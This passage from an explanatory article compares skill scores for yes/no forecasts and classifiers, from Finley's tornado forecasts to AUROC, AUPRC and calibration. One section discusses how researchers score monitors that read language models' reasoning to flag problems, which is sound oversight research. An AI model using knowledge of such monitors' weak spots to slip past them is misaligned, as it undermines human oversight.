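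Peirce took another route. Suppose that an infallible forecaster makes a share *i* of the forecasts, and that someone who knows nothing about the weather makes the rest, announcing a tornado at random with frequency *r*. When a tornado comes, the chance that an alarm preceded it is i + (1 − i)r. When none comes, only the ignorant forecaster can have raised an alarm, and the chance is (1 − i)r. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves *i*, which Peirce took as the measure of success:

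Peirce score = recall − share of negative cases flagged = recall + specificity − 1

Finley's score is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. His results are what we would expect if the infallible forecaster had made 52% of the forecasts and the ignorant one had made the other 48%, announcing a tornado in 5.5% of those.

A constant system gets 0 on all three scores because it has exactly as many hits as chance would give it, which is none if it always says no and all 51 if it always says yes. The scores also remove the incentive in Stephenson's coin-toss example. Discarding half of Finley's tornado forecasts at random raises his accuracy but cuts his Peirce score from 0.523 to 0.261 and his Heidke score from 0.355 to 0.264.

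### Why the three scores disagree

All three have essentially the same numerator, as Murphy shows, and differ in what they divide it by. The differences are easiest to see if each score is written in terms of the 26.18 hits above chance:

score = excess hits / (excess hits + weighted misses + weighted false alarms)

The weights for Finley's 23 misses and 72 false alarms are:

| Score | Weight of a miss | Weight of a false alarm | Denominator | Result |
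|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert | 1 | 1 | 26.18 + 23 + 72 = 121.18 | 0.216 |
| Heidke | 0.5 | 0.5 | 26.18 + 11.5 + 36 = 73.68 | 0.355 |
| Peirce | 1 − prevalence = 0.982 | prevalence = 0.018 | 26.18 + 22.58 + 1.31 = 50.07 | 0.523 |

Finley's 72 false alarms were most of his mistakes, but together they count for less than two misses in the Peirce score, which is why his Peirce score is so much higher than his Heidke score. Ebert and Milne prove more generally that when an event is rare and the forecaster beats chance, the Peirce score exceeds the Heidke score exactly when false alarms outnumber misses. According to EUMeTrain's *Contingency table scoring for more than two forecast categories*, a teaching page for meteorologists, the versions of the two scores for more than two categories also differ only in the denominator.

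The three scores match at 0 and at 1, but a value in between means little unless the reader knows which score it is. The detector from the running example, with 90 hits, 10 misses and 495 false alarms, gets 0.14 from Gilbert's formula, 0.25 from Heidke's and 0.85 from Peirce's.

### Balanced accuracy, the Matthews coefficient and g-mean squared

Three more scores are common in machine learning. The first, balanced accuracy, is the average of recall and specificity, which is (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.925 for the detector. It equals (1 + Peirce score) / 2, so the two scores always rank systems in the same order. A constant system has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, or the reverse, so it scores 0.5.

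G-mean squared multiplies recall by specificity instead of averaging them. The name comes from the geometric mean, which is the square root of that product. The detector gets 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A constant system gets 0 because either its recall or its specificity is 0.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros, one for the system's answers and one for the truth:

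Matthews = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For the detector this is 841,500 / √(585 × 100 × 9,900 × 9,415) = 0.36. The coefficient runs from −1, for a system that is always wrong, to 1. Doolittle had reached its square in 1885 by multiplying Peirce's score by the same score with forecasts and outcomes swapped. The swapped version, which meteorologists now call the Clayton score, is precision minus the share of unflagged cases that are positive. For Finley it is 0.280 − 0.009 = 0.271, and the product, 0.523 × 0.271 = 0.142, is the square of his Matthews coefficient of 0.377. Squaring removes the sign, so, as Doolittle noticed, a forecaster who was wrong every time would get a perfect 1.

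| Score | Also called | Constant system | Coin flip | Finley | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert | Equitable threat score | 0 | about 0 | 0.216 | 0.143 |
| Heidke | Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.250 |
| Matthews | Phi coefficient | 0/0, usually set to 0 | 0 | 0.377 | 0.360 |
| Peirce | Youden's J, informedness, true skill statistic, Hanssen–Kuipers score | 0 | 0 | 0.523 | 0.850 |
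| Balanced accuracy | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.761 | 0.925 |
| G-mean squared | | 0 | 0.25 | 0.535 | 0.855 |

Finley does better than the detector on the first three scores and much worse on the last three. His alarms were right more often (28% against 15%), but he missed far more of the events.

Unlike F1, these scores stay the same if "no event" is treated as the positive class. Gilbert checked this for his own score and got 0.216 both ways.

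### The requirement that all guessing score the same

In the coin-flip column, g-mean squared differs from the other scores. A system that flags a random share *q* of cases has a recall of *q* and a specificity of 1 − *q*, so its average score is *q*(1 − *q*). This is 0 when *q* is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when *q* is one half, so the Dutch Draw baseline for this metric is roughly 0.25.

Meteorologists have a name for the property that g-mean squared lacks. Gandin and Murphy called a score equitable in 1992 if it met two requirements. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010), in *Equitability Revisited*, restate them:

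1. Every random forecaster, including one who always gives the same answer, must have the same expected score.
2. The score must be a weighted sum of the four cells of the confusion matrix, with weights that may depend on the prevalence but on nothing else in the table.

Hogan and colleagues defend the first requirement by showing that if one way of guessing earns more than another, a forecaster with real skill can score below a guesser and would do better to guess instead. G-mean squared has this flaw. Suppose a second detector flags 119 of the 10,000 cases in the running example, catching 20 of the 100 positives with 99 false alarms. Its alarms are right 17% of the time, which is 17 times the prevalence. But its g-mean squared is 0.20 × 0.99 = 0.198, while a coin flip gets 0.25. The Peirce score ranks them correctly, with 0.19 for the detector and 0 for the coin flip.

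Gilbert's score also fails the first requirement, though only slightly, despite its modern name of "equitable threat score". Suppose there are four occasions, two of them with events, and a forecaster places two alarms at random. Both alarms hit one time in six, which scores 1, and both miss one time in six, which scores −1/3. Otherwise the score is 0. The average is 0.11, because a lucky hit raises the numerator and shrinks the denominator. The Heidke score for the same three outcomes is 1, −1 and 0, so it averages 0. Hogan and colleagues find that the bias in Gilbert's score falls below 0.01 once there are more than about 30 forecasts, so it hardly matters for most test sets.

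Some other scores depend heavily on the number of forecasts. Stephenson proposed an odds ratio skill score, (TP × TN − FP × FN) / (TP × TN + FP × FN), on which Finley gets 0.957. With 1,000 forecasts and a prevalence of 2%, a random forecaster who predicts events about as often as they occur averages around −0.5, and the average comes within 0.01 of zero only above 25,000 forecasts. Ebert and Milne object that the score gives a perfect 1 to any forecaster who has some correct answers of both kinds and either no misses or no false alarms. A system that correctly flagged one positive and answered "no" to the other 9,999 of the 10,000 cases would score 1 despite missing 99 of the 100 events.

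Gandin and Murphy proved that only the Peirce score, or a linear function of it such as balanced accuracy, meets both requirements. This result depends heavily on the second requirement. The Heidke score gives every guesser an expected score of 0 and fails only because it is not a weighted sum of the required kind. Hogan and colleagues see no need for the second requirement. They suspect that Gandin and Murphy adopted it to make the mathematics tractable, and they object that every score of this kind approaches a fixed value as events become rarer, which makes it a poor guide to skill at forecasting very rare events. Without the second requirement, equitability excludes g-mean squared but still allows several other scores.

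### Ebert and Milne's case for the Peirce score

Ebert and Milne give a different argument for the Peirce score, aimed at rare and severe events such as avalanches. They set three requirements and conclude that Peirce's is the only skill score in the forecasting literature that meets them.

First, a score must correct for success by chance. Accuracy doesn't, and neither does F1 or any other score built only from precision and recall.

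The next requirement is based on the philosophical idea of "direction of fit". Elizabeth Anscombe described a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match a list, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote. Ebert and Milne argue that a forecaster is like the detective, because forecasts have to match the weather. They call it a poor joke for a forecaster to say that the score would have been higher if more tornadoes had occurred. A score should therefore take the numbers of events and non-events as fixed and measure how many of each the forecaster got right, as recall and specificity do. Precision instead takes the forecasts as given and measures how well the weather matched them.

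On this view the Heidke score is incoherent. It estimates chance success from the 100 alarms that Finley raised, but it treats 2,803 correct answers as the best possible performance. That total is impossible with 100 alarms, because there were only 51 tornadoes and at least 49 of the alarms had to be false.

Their last requirement is that a miss must count for more than a false alarm, because missing a severe event is usually worse. They compare two forecasters with 5 hits, 500 correct "no" forecasts and 6 errors each:

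| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Heidke | Peirce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 1 | 5 | 98.8% | 0.619 | 0.823 |
| Forecast B | 5 | 1 | 98.8% | 0.619 | 0.498 |

The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because A had 6 events to predict and B had 10. If A had faced B's 10 events and again made one miss and five false alarms, A would have had 9 hits and a Heidke score of 0.744, against B's 0.619. So when both face the same events, the Heidke score is also higher for the forecaster with fewer misses, though by a smaller margin than the Peirce score (0.890 for A against 0.498 for B). Ebert and Milne themselves prove that, for rare events, an extra miss always lowers the Heidke score by more than an extra false alarm does.

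The argument about direction of fit is stronger, but it is about what forecasting skill is. Someone who has just received an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be true, which is what precision measures. Ebert and Milne exclude the value of forecasts to their users from their argument, so a reader can accept their account of skill and still want precision as a second score.

They then apply the scores to a study of avalanche forecasting by Heierli and colleagues (2004), which used a nearest-neighbor method. It finds the past days most like today and forecasts an avalanche if at least *k* of them had one, so a lower *k* produces more warnings. Avalanches occurred on 7% of days in the Swiss data and 20% in the Scottish data.

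| Score to maximize | Best k, Switzerland | Best k, Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Peirce | 2 | 3 |
| Heidke | 3 | 5 |

In the Swiss data, fewer than a third of the warnings were right at any value of the threshold k, so anyone who cared only about accuracy would set k so high that no warnings went out. Ebert and Milne would choose k by the Peirce score and use accuracy only to break ties.

### False alarms and the Peirce score

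The main objection to the Peirce score is that false alarms barely affect it when events are rare. CAWCR notes that it tends toward recall, because correct negatives dominate the table. Finley's score of 0.523, for example, is close to his recall of 0.549. In the running example, one more hit adds 1/100 to the score and one more false alarm subtracts 1/9,900, so one hit offsets 99 false alarms.

A system that maximizes the Peirce score should therefore flag every case that is likelier than average to be positive. If a case has probability *p* of being positive, flagging it changes the expected score by p/100 − (1 − p)/9,900, which is above zero whenever p exceeds 1%, the prevalence. To get the highest Peirce score, Finley would have had to announce a tornado whenever the chance was above 1.8%.

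The next table compares the running detector with a version that raises twice as many false alarms and with a more cautious detector that misses 10 more events.

| | Running detector | Twice the false alarms | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits out of 100 | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| False alarms | 495 | 990 | 80 |
| Peirce | 0.850 | 0.800 | 0.792 |
| G-mean squared | 0.855 | 0.810 | 0.794 |
| Kappa | 0.250 | 0.137 | 0.611 |
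| Matthews | 0.360 | 0.256 | 0.628 |

Doubling the false alarms lowers the Peirce score by only 0.05 but cuts kappa by almost half. The cautious detector is right in half of its alarms, and it ranks last on the Peirce score but first on kappa and Matthews. Compared with it, the running detector finds 10 more events but raises 415 more false alarms, or about 41 for each extra event. Whether the extra events justify the false alarms depends on what the alarms are for, so no formula that uses only the four counts can settle it.

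Ebert and Milne admit that the Peirce score encourages more alarms than the Heidke score does, but they consider this a merit because it comes from taking misses seriously. They may well be right about avalanches above a village. However, the Peirce score weights misses by the rarity of the event, regardless of its severity. A missed printer jam gets the same weight as a missed avalanche if the two events are equally rare, and Ebert and Milne grant that the score would give misses too little weight for events that are severe but very common.

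False alarms can be expensive or harmful. More than 130 avalanche paths threaten a 40-kilometer stretch of the Trans-Canada Highway at Rogers Pass, and closing the road needlessly is expensive. In 1887 Adolphus Greely, the head of the Signal Corps, doubted that tornado forecasts should be issued. A tornado's track is tiny compared with a state or county, and Greely reported a belief that "the harm done by such a prediction would eventually be greater" than the harm done by the tornado itself. For many years afterward, official US forecasts avoided the word "tornado".

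Hogan and colleagues recommend reporting any measure of skill alongside the frequency bias, which is the number of alarms divided by the number of events. Finley's frequency bias was 100 / 51, or about 2. The running detector's is 5.85 and the cautious detector's is 1.6. These values show how far alarms outnumber events, which the Peirce score does not show.

### The case for the Matthews coefficient and the case against

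The Matthews coefficient takes precision into account as well as recall and specificity, since it is the geometric mean of the Peirce and Clayton scores (when both are positive). To score well, a system needs to find the events and also be right when it raises an alarm. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) gives the usual arguments for it: it stays balanced when the classes differ in size, and no single cell of the table can dominate it. Chicco and colleagues call it the most informative single score for a yes/no classifier. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) reports this claim and disputes it.

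One objection is that the coefficient depends on the prevalence. The following figures are for a detector that always has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95:

| Prevalence | Peirce | Kappa | Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.1% | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The same detector may therefore have a Matthews coefficient of 0.75 on one test set and 0.36 on another. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) shows that, on a plot of recall against the share of negatives flagged, systems with the same Matthews coefficient lie on an ellipse whose shape changes with the prevalence.

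All these ellipses cross at the two corners that stand for always-no and always-yes, which is why the coefficient has no value there. Near the corners it is jumpy. A system that flags a single case out of the 10,000, correctly, has a Matthews coefficient of 0.10 and a Peirce score of 0.01. (If the one flag is wrong, both are just below zero.)

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* describes a subtler problem with the Matthews coefficient, which appears even when the classes are balanced. Suppose a test has 100 positive and 100 negative cases. One system gets 80 of each right. Another catches 60 positives and raises no false alarms. Both have an accuracy of 0.80 and a Peirce score of 0.60, but the Matthews coefficient is 0.60 for the first and 0.65 for the second, which says "no" more often. That advantage is arbitrary, because giving one answer more often is neither good nor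 bad in itself. The paper recommends expected cost instead, which requires the evaluator to state how bad each error is.

With three or more classes, extra mistakes can raise the Matthews coefficient. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives an example in which adding errors to a table raises Matthews from 0.00 to 0.07 and kappa from 0.00 to 0.02. This cannot happen with two classes, because adding errors to a table with a score of zero cannot make TP × TN − FP × FN positive.

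The most important practical objection to kappa and Matthews is that they depend on prevalence, but this dependence reflects a real difference. An alarm from the same detector is less trustworthy when events are rarer, and a score that doesn't change with prevalence can't show that. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) says that recall and specificity give only a partial perspective because they ignore prevalence. If two detectors were tested on data with different prevalences, the Peirce score or balanced accuracy is the fairer measure. If they were tested on the same data, and its prevalence is close to what users will meet, kappa and Matthews reveal large numbers of false alarms that the Peirce score would hide. An author who reports recall, specificity, prevalence and the number of cases lets readers rebuild the whole confusion matrix and compute whichever score they like.

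### How researchers score monitors that read a model's reasoning

The choice between these scores has come up again in research on AI oversight. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A monitor is a second model that reads this reasoning and flags signs of a problem.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI used g-mean squared to score such monitors in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), and several groups have followed them. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) describes it as the product of the monitor's sensitivity and specificity, which is 0 for a monitor that always flags or never flags. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product to compare monitors on 11 kinds of behavior.

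Recall needs adjusting in experiments that add a cue to a question, such as a remark that most doctors favor answer D, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the cue changed the model's answer. The model would sometimes have chosen D anyway, and the monitor should not be penalized for not flagging those answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) gives the correction. If the model picks D 60% of the time with the cue and 20% without it, the cue accounts for at least two thirds of the D answers given with the cue. A monitor that flags half of those D answers gets a recall of 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts recall this way and combines it with specificity measured both with and without the cue.

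The correction keeps constant monitors at 0, but it raises a guessing monitor's score as much as a real one's. In this example, a monitor that flagged at random half the time would also get a recall of 0.75. A random monitor's score therefore depends on how strongly the cue influenced the model, and a paper that uses the adjusted score would do well to report the random monitor's score too.

Even without the adjustment, very different monitors can have the same g-mean squared. A monitor with recall and specificity of 0.62 scores 0.38, as does one with recall of 0.40 and specificity of 0.96. Their Peirce scores are 0.24 and 0.36, and if the behavior is rare, the second monitor's alarms are far more likely to be correct. *Value Leakage* avoids this ambiguity by reporting recall and specificity. Specificity was at or near 1 for every model it tested, so the differences in g-mean squared came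 mostly from recall.

A score of 0 is also ambiguous. In the comparison by Yan and colleagues, the safety classifier QwenGuard-8B scores 0.00 on 7 of the 11 behaviors when the monitoring instructions are specific. The product alone does not show whether the classifier flagged everything or nothing, and those two faults need opposite fixes.

Other researchers have kept balanced accuracy. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models check 237 worked physics solutions for mistakes, and used balanced accuracy, where chance is 0.5, as their main measure of detection. Without the correct answer to compare against, the models averaged 0.637. That is 0.274 on the Peirce scale, a little over a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect detection, though a reader used to ordinary accuracy might take 0.637 to mean nearly two thirds of the way to perfect.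 For a monitor that might be barely better than guessing, balanced accuracy has an advantage over g-mean squared because every way of guessing, constant or random, gets the same known score.

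## Scores for rankings and probabilities

All the scores described so far need a "yes" or "no" for every case. Most detectors first produce a number, such as an estimated probability of an avalanche, and answer "yes" when it exceeds a threshold. Different users may want different thresholds, so evaluators often score the numbers directly. They can check whether positives tend to get higher numbers than negatives, which depends only on the order of the cases. They can also check whether the numbers are accurate as probabilities. A system that gives every case the same number should fail the first check, but it can pass some versions of the second.

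### Area under the ROC and precision–recall curves

To draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, an evaluator lowers the threshold step by step and plots recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of negatives flagged. The curve starts where the system flags nothing and ends where it flags everything. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counting as half.

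The running detector gives only two scores, flagged and unflagged, so the pairs are easy to count:

| Positive and negative in the pair | Share of pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the positive is flagged | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 1 |
| Both or neither flagged | 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.140 | 0.5 |
| Only the negative is flagged | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0 |

Its AUROC is 0.855 + 0.070 = 0.925, which equals its balanced accuracy, as it always does with a single threshold. A system that gives every case the same score ties every pair and gets 0.5. Random scores also average 0.5. Prevalence doesn't affect AUROC, because each pair contains one positive and one negative.

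The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall at the same thresholds. The usual estimate of the area under it (AUPRC) is average precision, the mean of the precision values at each positive in the ranking. Random scores give an AUPRC of roughly the prevalence. If all scores are equal, the only threshold that flags anything flags everything, so AUPRC is also the prevalence, which *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) describes as the standard convention. The detector in the running example gets 0.9 × 0.154 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.139, about 14 times the no-skill value of 0.01.

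An AUPRC therefore means little without the prevalence. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, give the example of CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. Researchers who use it to test anomaly detectors treat one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies, so random scores get an AUPRC of 0.90. Even a ranking that puts every negative above every positive gets more than zero. Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, derived the lowest precision possible at each level of recall, which gives these minimum areas:

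| Prevalence | AUPRC of random scores | Lowest possible AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.74 |

AUROC has fixed reference points, 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking, but it is noisy when there are few positives. Hermary and colleagues scored 100 sets of random predictions at each class ratio and warn that a single lucky run can reach about 0.75. The noise depends mostly on the number of positives. With 100 positives among 10,000 cases, the AUROC of random scores has a standard deviation of 0.03. With 5 among 500, it is 0.13, so about one random system in six would score above 0.63.

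### How careless handling of ties rewards a constant system

Evaluation code often sorts the cases by score and goes through them one at a time, which puts tied cases in an order that didn't come from the system. A system that gives every case the same score can then get a perfect AUROC of 1 if the positives come first in the file, or 0 if they come last.

*A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (Song and Lee, 2026) shows that the order within ties can move AUROC up or down by half the share of tied pairs. For the detector in the running example, AUROC could be anywhere from 0.855 to 0.995. Song and Lee tested four models that read images and text. They used each model's answer about a video clip, either "yes" or "no" or a numerical rating, as the clip's anomaly score. On a set of surveillance videos, AUROC differed by 31 percentage points on average between the best and worst orders. The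 gap fell to 0.2 points when they used the probabilities that the models assigned to the possible answers, because few clips then had equal scores.

Some published results have depended on this fault. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth and colleagues, 2019) examined systems that fill in missing facts by ranking thousands of candidate answers. Some evaluators had put the correct answer at the top of the list before sorting, which kept it ahead of any tied candidates, so a model with constant output would have received a perfect score. In one example, 8,520 of 14,541 wrong candidates had exactly the same score as the correct answer. A method called CapsE had a reported mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank) of 0.523, which fell to 0.150 when the correct answer was placed at random among its ties.

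The same fault turned up seven years later in systems that recommend items to groups of people. Ma and Cheng (2026), in *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?*, found that several recent methods squeezed their scores into a narrow range during training, which produced many exact ties, while the test code listed the correct item first. On one dataset, the DHMAE method had an average of about 5,500 items tied for first place. It appeared to rank the correct item first in 97.8% of tests, but in only 0.02% when ties were broken randomly. After Ma and Cheng removed the squeezing step and broke ties fairly, the recent methods no longer consistently outperformed older ones. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026) reports similar swings of 0.55 to 0.68, on a scale from 0 to 1, in recommendation scores for Amazon products and films.

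AUPRC has a further problem, which affects even code that treats tied cases together. Some software starts the curve at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, then draws a straight line to the first real point. A constant system has only one real point, with a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence. The area under the line is (1 + π) / 2:

| At 1% prevalence | Average precision | Area under straight lines |
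|---|---|---|
| Same score for every case | 0.010 | 0.505 |
| Running detector | 0.139 | 0.527 |

With the straight lines, a useful detector scores almost the same as a system that cannot tell the cases apart. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) compared ten tools that they estimate researchers have used in more than 3,000 studies. For one immune-cell classifier that gave only yes/no answers, the tools produced six different AUPRC values between 0.416 and 0.684. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first or last depending on the tool.

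Song and Lee found that the straight-line method can also reverse a comparison. On a set of violent videos, one model's yes/no answers scored 74.1% by this method, and the same model's probabilities scored 70.6%. By average precision, the yes/no answers scored 50.7% and the probabilities 70.3%. The area of 74.1% was too high, because no threshold on the yes/no answers gave a precision above 52.2%.

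A quick safeguard is to run the evaluation code on identical scores twice, once with the positives listed first and once with them last. Both runs should return 0.5 for AUROC and the prevalence for AUPRC.

### A high AUROC with mostly false alarms

The detector in the running example has an AUROC of 0.925, which would look strong in most papers, yet 85% of its alarms are false. As with the Peirce score, false alarms barely lower AUROC when events are rare, because AUROC compares one positive with one negative at a time, while the test set has 99 negatives for every positive. If the prevalence fell to 0.1% and the detector kept its recall and specificity, AUROC would still be 0.925, but 98% of the alarms would be false.

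An even higher AUROC does not rule this out. Suppose a system ranks 99 negatives first, then all 100 positives, then the other 9,801 negatives. Every positive outranks 99% of the negatives, so AUROC is 0.99. But an inspector who only had time to check the top 99 cases would find no positives. AUPRC is 0.31 here, which indicates a problem near the top of the ranking.

### Is AUPRC better for rare events?

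Many researchers conclude from examples like these that AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare. The guide *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says that AUROC can be deceptive when classes are severely imbalanced and that the precision–recall curve is often more informative. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for classifying rare cases, gives a similar reason for reporting AUPRC.

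In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to refute this as a general rule. They first express both areas in terms of the false positive rates found by using each positive case's score in turn as the threshold. AUROC is 1 minus the average of those rates. AUPRC is also 1 minus an average, but each rate is first divided by the share of all cases that score above the threshold, and the average is then multiplied by the share of negatives. Few cases score above a high threshold, so AUPRC gives much more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking. AUPRC also depends on prevalence, which affects both the share of negatives and the share of cases above each threshold, but prevalence is the same for every model tested on the same data.

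Their second theorem concerns single mistakes, where a negative is ranked immediately above a positive. Correcting any such mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more if the mistake is nearer the top. In the running test set, correcting one mistake raises AUROC by about 0.000001 wherever it is. If the negative is in first place and the positive in second, correcting the mistake raises average precision by 0.005. If the negative is in 1,000th place and the positive below it is the 90th positive from the top, the gain is 0.0000009, less than 1/5,000 as large.

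The theorem that correcting a higher-ranked mistake raises the score more is too strong as stated, at least for average precision. Suppose a ranking has, from the top, five negatives, five positives, one negative and one positive. Swapping the fifth negative with the positive just below it adds 0.0056 to average precision, but swapping the last negative with the last positive adds 0.0076, because precision rises in between. The theorem is true whenever precision falls steadily down the list, as it roughly does in a good ranking, so the broader point still holds.

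The third theorem is about fairness between two groups of people. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate for the group with fewer positives. As positives in that group become rarer, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be entirely within the other group. A developer who selects models by AUPRC may therefore improve them mainly for the group where positives are more common.

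McDermott and colleagues tested this on simulated data with prevalences of 5% and 1% in the two groups and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. In one experiment, they made 50 successive corrections, each time choosing the one that most improved the metric. In another, they shuffled the scores slightly, picked the best of 15 shuffles and repeated this 25 times. When they optimized AUROC, both groups improved together. When they optimized AUPRC, the 5% group improved more than the 1% group, which got worse in the shuffling experiment. Each group had only 100 or 200 members, so the 1% group would have had about one or two positives. The experiments illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how large the effect is in practice.

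The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public datasets and compared groups by sex and by race in each. The results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, but when prevalences differed more, selecting models by AUPRC favored the higher-prevalence group more than selecting by AUROC did. The correlation between the difference in prevalence and the size of this effect was 0.905, but this is based on only eight comparisons.

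They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the general claim for AUPRC. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

"A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance" recommends choosing between the two scores based on how the model will be used. It recommends AUROC when that use is not yet known, when misses are especially harmful, or when several groups must benefit equally from a scarce resource. It recommends AUPRC when false alarms are the more serious error and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

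This seems right, but AUPRC has more uses than the word "refute" suggests, because rare events and limited time to follow up alarms often go together. A fraud team that can investigate only 100 of 10,000 payments cares about the top of the ranking, which AUPRC weights most heavily. That is a good reason to use AUPRC, and it would be just as good if fraud were common. Precision among the top 100 payments would measure what the team cares about more directly than AUPRC or AUROC.

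The choice between ROC area and precision–recall area matters only when the curves cross. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) restates the result that one forecast dominates another on ROC curves exactly when it dominates on precision–recall curves. If one forecast is at least as good as another at every threshold, its area will be at least as large on both measures.

Researchers disagree about whether AUROC is misleading for rare events. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They think AUPRC is usually lower on rare events because it measures something else, and that AUROC does not overstate performance. For medical models, they recommend reporting AUROC, checking the predicted probabilities, and measuring clinical usefulness with a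 score such as net benefit.

*Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of methods that predict missing connections in networks, recommends AUPRC as the first choice. It found that AUROC and AUPRC often ranked methods quite differently on imbalanced test sets. This disagreement shows that the choice of measure matters, but not which ranking is right. Hermary and colleagues also find AUPRC useful for anomaly detection, because its no-skill value is easy to calculate and random scoring gives results close to that value.

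*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC and AUPRC for its purpose of controlling the share of alarms that are false. AUROC does not account for that share, and AUPRC measures how low it can be at each level of recall. The paper instead sets a limit on the share and measures the highest recall possible within it. This is easier to act on than either area for someone who knows what share of false alarms is tolerable.

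### Precision–recall–gain curves

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, proposed to repair the precision–recall curve. They object that its baseline moves with prevalence and that AUPRC takes an ordinary average of precision values, although F1 combines precision and recall through a harmonic mean. Their solution is to rescale both axes so that the prevalence becomes 0 and a perfect value stays at 1:

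precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) × recall)

The always-yes system has a precision of π, the prevalence, and a recall of 1, so its precision gain is 0 and its recall gain is 1 at any prevalence. Systems with the same F1 as always-yes lie on the straight line where the two gains add up to 1. A detector whose gains add up to more than 1 therefore beats always-yes, the best constant system, on F1.

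Flach and Kull tested how much the change matters on 886 classification tasks, with 30 models in each. Ranking models by the area under the new curve instead of the ordinary AUPRC changed the best model in 24% of tasks and the top three in 58%. Ranking by AUROC instead of AUPRC changed the best model in 29% of tasks and the top three in 65%.

The correction works less well for very rare events. The running detector has a precision of 0.154 but a precision gain of 0.944, and its two gains average 0.972. The cautious detector from the previous section, with 80 hits and 80 false alarms, averages 0.994. Their F1 scores are 0.263 and 0.615, so the rescaling shrinks a difference of 0.352 to 0.022. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini and colleagues, 2019) calls the area "hardly usable" under extreme imbalance. The original code has been another obstacle. It had known faults and had gone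 unmaintained for years, so the evaluation toolbox *meval* (2025) includes a new implementation.

### Calibration and the forecaster who always states the base rate

A ranking score cannot show whether probabilities are right. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model with an AUROC of 0.91 that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC or AUPRC, but it would make even a woman at extremely high risk appear safe.

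Such a change destroys calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens in 10% of the cases given a probability of 10%, in 30% of those given 30%, and so on. At a prevalence of 1%, a forecaster who gives every case a probability of 1% is perfectly calibrated. Meteorologists call this forecaster climatological. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that calibration alone does not make forecasts useful.

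Expected calibration error is a common measure of calibration. The evaluator sorts forecasts into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of cases that were positive, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin. The climatological forecaster gets the best possible score, zero. Always stating 0% gives an error of only 0.01, because the forecast is one percentage point below the share of cases that were positive.

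A version of the detector in the running example states a probability of 30% for the cases it flags. Only 15.4% of those cases are positive, so its calibration error is about 0.009 even if its forecasts for the other cases are exact. By this measure it does worse than the forecaster who knows only the base rate, and barely better than the one who always states zero. Calibration error is therefore worth reporting only alongside a score that also rewards distinguishing positive cases from negative ones.

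### Proper scoring rules

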